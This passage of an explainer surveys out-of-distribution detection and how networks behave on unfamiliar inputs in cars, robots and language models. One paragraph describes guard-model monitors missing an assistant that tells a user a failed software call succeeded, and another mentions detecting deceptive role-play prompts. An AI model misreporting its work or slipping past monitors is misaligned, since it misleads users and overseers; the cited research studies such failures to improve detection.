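where b is the share of situations that are dangerous, t is the share of those that the detector finds, and f is the share of ordinary situations that cause a false alarm. When b is small, f matters most. To find 95 per cent of the dangerous situations and have half of all alarms be real, the detector could raise a false alarm in only about one ordinary situation in 10,500. Such a detector can still be useful if an alarm triggers something cheap, like easing off the accelerator, but not if it stops the car.

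### Which differences matter

Nearly every situation is new in some detail, usually a harmless one, so a detector that flagged every unseen combination would raise alarms almost constantly. Designers therefore have to choose which differences count, through the features they include, the task they train the network on and the threshold they set.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare deciding when an image counts as new to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains you can remove from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. Standard tests count an image as unknown if its label was not among the training labels, even when the two labels are as close as "African elephant" and "African bush elephant". Long and colleagues instead sorted images into eight levels by how much their content differed from the training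 images. For most detectors, the AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the smallest difference to the largest.

The images were also sorted by difference in style. In a set of generated images, extreme styles such as paper cut-outs made several detectors more likely to classify an image as unknown. A paper cut-out of a dog still shows a dog, so these detectors were partly responding to style, which should not matter here.

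Driving research mostly focuses on detecting unfamiliar objects. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) gives debris, animals and unfamiliar vehicle types as examples. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) starts from the useful question of what information a car needs about an object, but it also defines unknown objects as those missing from the training set. A stop sign on a billboard doesn't count as unknown under this definition, because stop signs were in the training set.

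*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes an image detector that checks how familiar parts fit together. It splits an object into parts, matches them with the parts in training images and measures how much their positions differ. To test it, the researchers had an image generator draw familiar objects with a part in an impossible place, such as a cup with its handle inside. Existing detectors had AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.76 on these images, and the new one reached 0.94.

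On real photographs of objects that share parts but arrange them differently, the new detector scored only 0.75, and the strongest existing ones scored about 0.70. The generated images may therefore have been easier to recognise for other reasons, such as their style. The full method also processes only 1.5 images per second, so a car at 100 km/h travels 19 metres between images. It checks parts within one object, so it would need to be extended to relations between objects to detect a traffic light on a truck.

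### Detecting failure instead of novelty

Some robotics researchers try to detect failure directly, which avoids having to decide which differences matter. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) point out that an unfamiliar state need not lead to failure, and that a robot can fail when nothing looks unusual. They combine two signals. The first is the Mahalanobis distance in the policy's last layer of activations. The second is the disagreement between successive plans. Many robot policies plan several movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so the old and new plans overlap. Large, persistent differences where they overlap suggest failure.

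The best signal for detecting failures depended on the task. The researchers tested the policy π0.5 on real robots and scored each signal by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a detector that finds every failure without false alarms. On a task with blocks, plan differences scored 0.95, activations 0.73 and both together 0.81. On a task with drawers, plan differences scored 0.62, activations 0.69 and both together 0.68.

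Both signals take little computation, which matters because a slow detector delays the robot's actions and can push it into unfamiliar states. But a robot's plans may be consistent even when it is reaching for the wrong object. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor, Sentinel, that detects some of these cases by adding a vision-language model to assess from video whether the robot is making progress.

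A detector can also learn from examples of failure. *SAFE* (2025) trains a detector on a policy's activations in successful and failed runs on some tasks, then tests it on others. *SAFECAST* (2026) reports that such detectors can warn late or not at all when the images, the instructions or both differ from those used to calibrate them. Training on examples with changes to both images and instructions made the detector more robust than training on changes to only one. This suggests that detectors, like policies, benefit from training on combinations.

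### What counts as new for a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so every token is familiar and only combinations can be new. With a list of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible passages of 20 tokens, so most long prompts have probably never occurred. Models still answer most of them sensibly, including questions about objects that the user has just invented. Being unseen is therefore a poor definition of OOD for a language model.

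The training data don't provide a clear boundary either. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that training on broad collections of web text has blurred the line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. Researchers therefore often compare prompts with a narrower set of texts, such as those used for a particular task. In an example from *AP-OOD* (2026), a model trained to summarise news articles receives a cooking recipe.

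One method, described in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), compares the probabilities that a model gives a text before and after training for its job. Here is an example with invented log-probabilities, where numbers closer to zero mean a more likely text:

| Text | Before training on news | After training on news | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| News report with many rare names | −110 | −90 | +20 |
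| Short recipe | −30 | −40 | −10 |

The trained model's scores alone would make the recipe look more familiar than the report, because −40 is closer to zero than −90. But training on news made the report more likely and the recipe less likely, so the change in likelihood correctly identifies the recipe as the unfamiliar text.

Detectors that use a language model's activations often average them over all tokens, which can hide an unusual combination. *AP-OOD* illustrates the problem with familiar and unfamiliar sequences that have the same average. For example, activations of 1, 1, 1, 1 and of 0, 2, 0, 2 both average 1. The paper proposes using information from the individual tokens.

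*Trust The Typical* (2026) applies OOD detection to safety. It represents each text as a list of numbers and finds that most safe texts lie at a similar distance from their average. It treats texts outside this typical region as suspect. According to the paper, prompts designed to trick a model, including role-play, are OOD by definition because they must deviate from natural language. That seems too strong, since someone can write a deceptive role-play request in ordinary prose.

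A word's meaning can also change while the text stays the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something positive. If people use it in the same sentences as before, this is a pure task shift, and a detector that receives only the text cannot find it.

For safety, it is probably most useful to compare a new case with the data that taught the system the behaviour in question. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) does this with guard models, which check conversations for unsafe behaviour. In one example, the guard model's training data includes only successful calls by an assistant to other software. In the test, a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it succeeded. This need not be new to the language model, since its training text probably includes many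 failed software calls, but the guard model's training data has no examples of an assistant responding to one. Guard models often missed unfamiliar kinds of bad behaviour like this, and combining them with out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors improved detection.

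## What a network does when no learned behaviour clearly fits

When a detector misses a new combination, the car follows whatever its network outputs. That output could revert to a default, blend the nearest learned behaviours, continue as it would at the edge of the training data, or change erratically.

Suppose a car is doing 100 km/h in a 50 km/h zone when a stationary obstacle appears ahead. In training, it drove at up to 55 km/h on town streets and at 100 km/h only on open roads. If the brakes take one second to act and then slow the car at 7 m/s², as in the earlier examples, it needs 83 metres to stop.

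| Outcome | What the car does | Speed at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Hardly brakes, because the average command in its training data is close to holding its speed | Nearly 100 km/h |
| Blend | Brakes at 55 metres, halfway between the distances for 50 in town and 100 on an open road | 71 km/h |
| Edge | Brakes at 32 metres, as it would at 55 in town | 96 km/h |
| Erratic | Brakes and releases from one image to the next | Unpredictable |

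None of these stops the car in time, but a network that applied its open-road behaviour would brake at 83 metres and stop. Picking one learned behaviour is a fifth possibility, and some robot policies do it, although they don't always pick the right one.

### Reverting to a default

A common belief is that neural networks behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs and are confidently wrong. Kang, Setlur and colleagues challenged it in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023). They found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs often drift towards one constant answer. This is usually close to the best answer the network could give without any input, which they call the optimal constant solution:

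f* = argmin over f of (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

Here the yᵢ are the N correct answers in the training data, and L is the loss, the penalty that training is designed to minimise. With a squared-error loss, f* is the average of the correct answers. For a classifier, f* is each label's share of the training data, so a network trained on equal numbers of ten kinds of object would drift towards predicting a probability of 10 per cent for each.

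The researchers trained networks on eight data sets, seven of images and one of product reviews. The unfamiliar inputs included blurred faces, sketches of everyday objects and skin photographs from patients in other countries. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell its inputs from training inputs. A score of 0.5 meant the classifier could not tell them apart, and 1 meant it separated them perfectly. As the score rose, the networks' outputs generally moved closer to the default. This pattern appeared with three types of loss and with both convolutional networks and transformers. The reviews are weaker evidence than the images because their unfamiliar set contained only reviews the network had misclassified, and networks tend to be less sure of inputs they misclassify anyway.

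Each layer of a network multiplies its input by weights and adds constants called biases. The proposed explanation is that training fits the weights to a narrow set of patterns. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer and the biases increasingly determine the output. Kang and colleagues calculated what a network would output if the signal in a late layer were zero, and the result was close to the optimal constant solution. They also proved, for a simplified type of deep network, that an input produces only a small output if its signal in any layer has little component along one particular direction.

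In a car, a partly faded signal could make the network steer too little. If a car enters a bend with a radius of 500 metres at 200 km/h and the network steers for only half the curvature, the car drifts outwards by about 1.5 metres in the first second. With 0.9 metres to spare on each side, it leaves its lane after about 0.8 seconds.

The drift towards a default has exceptions. Digit images that the researchers had altered to fool a classifier produced stronger internal signals and pushed its outputs further from the default. Another network, which guessed people's ages from photographs, reverted to the default when faces were blurred, but guessed higher ages as the researchers added more impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

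If a network reverts to a default on unfamiliar inputs and that default is a cautious action, it becomes cautious without a separate detector for such inputs. Kang and colleagues demonstrated this with a task in which the reward was 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Their network learned to predict the reward of each choice. With ten equally common classes, a label chosen without looking at the image is right one time in ten, so its average reward is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. Abstaining is better, so it becomes the default. On four data sets, as images became less familiar, networks trained this way abstained more often and increasingly outscored ordinary classifiers, which almost never abstained.

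The same rewards would not make a car cautious. Suppose holding its speed is right in 90 per cent of situations and wrong in the rest. The average reward for holding speed is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, which is more than the 0 for slowing down. The penalty for a mistake would have to exceed 9 before slowing down became the default. A network that imitates human drivers has no such penalties. Its default is the average of what the drivers did, which on a motorway means going roughly straight at a steady speed.

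Designers can also change a language model's default through finetuning, the later training that adapts a general model to a task. In one experiment in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) finetuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. For the questions the model knew least about, the correct answer was B half the time and C the other half. As new questions became less familiar, the model's predictions approached 50 per cent for B and 50 per cent for C.

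In another experiment, the researchers replaced the training answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know", and the model then gave that reply more often as questions became less familiar. A model trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but not paired specifically with unfamiliar questions, gave the reply about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar ones. The model therefore learned when to abstain from the pairing of "I don't know" with unfamiliar questions.

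### When every feature is familiar

Neither study tested new combinations of familiar features. The fading-signal mechanism suggests a network may not revert to its default on such combinations, because familiar features can keep the signal strong.

A layer might have four units, for "fast", "slow", "motorway" and "town street", each of which outputs 1 when its feature is present. Fast driving on a motorway and fast driving in town each activate two units, so both produce a signal of length √2. If the layer instead has one unit for "fast on a motorway" and another for "slow in town", fast driving in town activates neither. The signal is then zero, and the biases determine the network's output.

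On this account, whether a network reverts depends on whether it represents the features separately or jointly. A network that steers by the road alone would not revert at all. This is an inference from the mechanism, and the experiments with blurred and noisy images neither confirm nor refute it.

### Steering left, right or straight ahead

Blending can be worse than either of the behaviours it combines. Suppose half the drivers in the training data steered 20° left around an obstacle and the other half steered 20° right. A network that outputs a single angle a, with right as positive, and trains on squared error has an expected error of

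½(a + 20)² + ½(a − 20)² = a² + 400

The error is lowest at a = 0, which sends the car straight into the obstacle. Always steering left would be safe, but its error is 800, twice as high, so training favours driving straight ahead.

In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found this failure in four simulated navigation tasks, each with two to sixteen valid routes. A network that output a single route averaged the valid ones and never succeeded. It also never succeeded on a real surgical robot that could grasp tissue in two ways, but another policy that had learned only one of the two grasps succeeded 85 per cent of the time.

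These failures come from conflicting demonstrations in familiar situations. A new combination has no demonstrations to average, so the network's response depends on how it generalises from nearby ones. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) argues that robot data are usually too sparse to contain two different actions for nearly the same observation. The paper compares networks that output a single action with networks that sample from a range of actions, on 28 standard tasks. Both kinds apparently learned to switch quickly between behaviours as the observation changed.

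The researchers also had a sampling network carry out the average of 64 sampled actions instead of a single sample. If the samples had been split between distinct behaviours, averaging should have ruined the network's performance. But success fell only from 80 to 76 per cent on a tool-hanging task, and by 2 percentage points on two others.

Quick switching prevents a blend at any one moment, but a car near the switching point might still steer left for one image and right for the next. The steering would look erratic, and the car could end up going roughly straight ahead.

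Diffusion policies, the kind of agent that crashed least in mixed roundabout traffic, often settle on a single behaviour. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports that ordinary diffusion policies used the rarer of two valid behaviours in only 2.4 to 4.4 per cent of runs on three simulated tasks.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, tested a diffusion policy in unfamiliar situations. They trained it on 30 demonstrations of a robot arm grasping a cup, each with the cup in a different place. These places covered the work area except for a square in the middle. The researchers then put the cup between the practised places, moved it slowly across the empty square, moved it out of the fixed camera's view and added distractions. A cup in the square resembles a new combination of familiar features, because its left–right and near–far positions had probably each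 occurred separately in training.

To distinguish blending from copying, they calculated

S = 1 − d₁/d₁₂

where d₁ is the distance between the arm's movement and the closest demonstration, and d₁₂ is the distance between the two closest demonstrations. A movement halfway between them scores 0.5 and an exact copy scores 1. In every test, the arm almost exactly repeated one demonstration. It did so even when a picture of a cat or dog replaced the image from the fixed camera. With such unfamiliar images, it tended to fall back on the same one or two demonstrations.

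In five of seven scenes with distractions, the policy copied the right movement, taken from the demonstration that matched the cup's position. The researchers caution that they used little data and that policies trained on much more might generalise properly. In their small tests on geometric shapes, networks interpolated where the training points were close together.

Robot policies built on much larger networks can also replay learned movements. In one test from *LIBERO-PRO*, the model reached for the spot where a bottle of salad dressing had been and closed its gripper on air. When the instruction was a meaningless string of letters, the model made nearly the same movements as for the original task.

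Replaying a learned behaviour would get a car around the obstacle, because steering left and steering right are both safe if the car commits to one. It might not help in the 50 zone. If the network replayed its driving at 50 in town, it would brake 28 metres before the obstacle, and the car would reach it just as the brakes took hold.

### Continuing past the edge of the data

When a feature goes beyond the range seen in training, the network can keep its output at the level it had at the edge of that range, or it can continue the trend. Suppose a car trained at up to 130 km/h is now doing 200. It needs 129 metres to stop from 130 km/h and 276 metres from 200. If the network still brakes 129 metres from an obstacle, the car hits it at 163 km/h. At 130 km/h, the stopping distance rises by about 6.2 metres for each extra metre per second, so a network that continues this trend brakes at 249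 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at 70 km/h.

Many networks continue the trend in their training data. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews why ReLU networks do this. These networks, a common type, divide their inputs into regions and apply a straight-line rule in each. The outermost regions have no outer limit, so the last rule applies however extreme the input becomes. A straight line cannot follow a quantity such as stopping distance, which depends on the square of the speed. The review also cites a proof that such networks can make predictions with arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data.

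This differs from the drift towards a constant because the inputs are different. Blurring a photograph weakens the patterns that a network uses, while raising a speed reading strengthens one of them. The age-guessing network reverted to its default for blurred faces but guessed higher and higher ages as noise added texture. A network that receives speed as a number is therefore more likely to continue a trend than to revert to a default.

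### Riché's five regimes

Maxime Riché's short online post *Speculations on (near) Out-Of-Distribution (OOD) regimes* lists what models might do in unfamiliar situations. The list is informal and speculative, and Riché cites a publication for only the first entry, the 2023 paper on drift towards a default.

| Situation | Riché's guess | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model can no longer extract useful information | It approaches its baseline behaviour | Good for images, with exceptions |
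| Features take extreme values | It behaves as it would at the edge of its training data | Mixed, since ReLU networks continue the trend instead of keeping the same output |
| Familiar values occur in a new mix ("inner OOD") | It mixes the closest learned behaviours | Weak, since the cup-grasping policy copied one demonstration |
| Inputs break the rules of thumb behind the other guesses | Those rules fail | Some, from images altered to fool a network |
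| Inputs are unlike the finetuning data but like the earlier training data | It returns to behaviour from the earlier training | None cited |

The experiments above do not rule out mixing in the third entry, a car doing 100 in a 50 zone. Braking distance varies smoothly with speed, so a network could easily output a distance between two that it has learned. A cup-grasping movement, by contrast, may work well enough when copied from one demonstration, without mixing.

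Riché also suggests that models learn rules of thumb for unfamiliar inputs, such as ignoring data that carry no information. A network that had learned no such rule could still revert to its default because its signal had faded.

### Whether confidence falls when performance does

An agent could compensate for a poor response by slowing down or asking for help if its confidence fell at the same time. *CalVLA* (2026) explains why the confidence of a robot policy trained on demonstrations may not fall. Imitation teaches the policy which action a person took, but not whether its own attempt will succeed.

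*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that a robot policy's confidence in its next movement can remain high after a task has already failed, especially near the end. A robot that has dropped a cup may still move its empty gripper to the shelf with high confidence. In one run, however, confidence fell sharply between 20 and 40 per cent of the way through and stayed low. The robot eventually knocked over a wine bottle and could not recover.

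*VLAConf* (2026), which estimates a robot's chance of success from its policy's internal activity, is probably the most relevant test for new combinations. On the changed LIBERO tasks described earlier, its estimates remained informative only when the researchers recalibrated them on each changed set of tasks. A car that meets a combination for the first time has no earlier attempts to calibrate on. The results also don't separate new combinations from other changes.

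Even after recalibration, the estimated chance of success was far too high for a few runs that failed. When meaning or lighting changed, the policy π0.5 had a high success rate, but its confidence estimates scored poorly. The score was the negative log-likelihood, which adds −log p for an outcome that the method gave probability p. A failure after an estimate of 99.9 per cent success adds 6.9, about as much as 6,900 successes with the same estimate. A handful of runs can therefore determine whether the average over many looks good or bad, and a robot relying on the estimates would not have stopped in those cases.

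Language-model agents can also be very overconfident when asked directly about their chance of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents for estimates before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77 per cent success rate but succeeded 22 per cent of the time. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews afterwards, even though the agents had less information beforehand. Asking an agent to look for bugs in its work gave the best-calibrated estimates.

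An agent's internal activity may predict its success better than its stated confidence does. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, 2026) trained two methods to predict success from the internal activity of three language models working on command-line, database and Python tasks. Both methods predicted success better than those that used only the generated text and its probabilities. A network can therefore contain information about likely failure that doesn't affect its text or actions.

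Training can bring some of that information into an agent's stated confidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for confidence that matched the eventual outcome of a household task in a text-based simulator. The average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the success rate did not fall. From its first step, the trained agent could recognise which tasks it would fail, but it was much less able to tell a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. A new combination on an otherwise routine drive is closer to the second problem, because the car usually completes the task.
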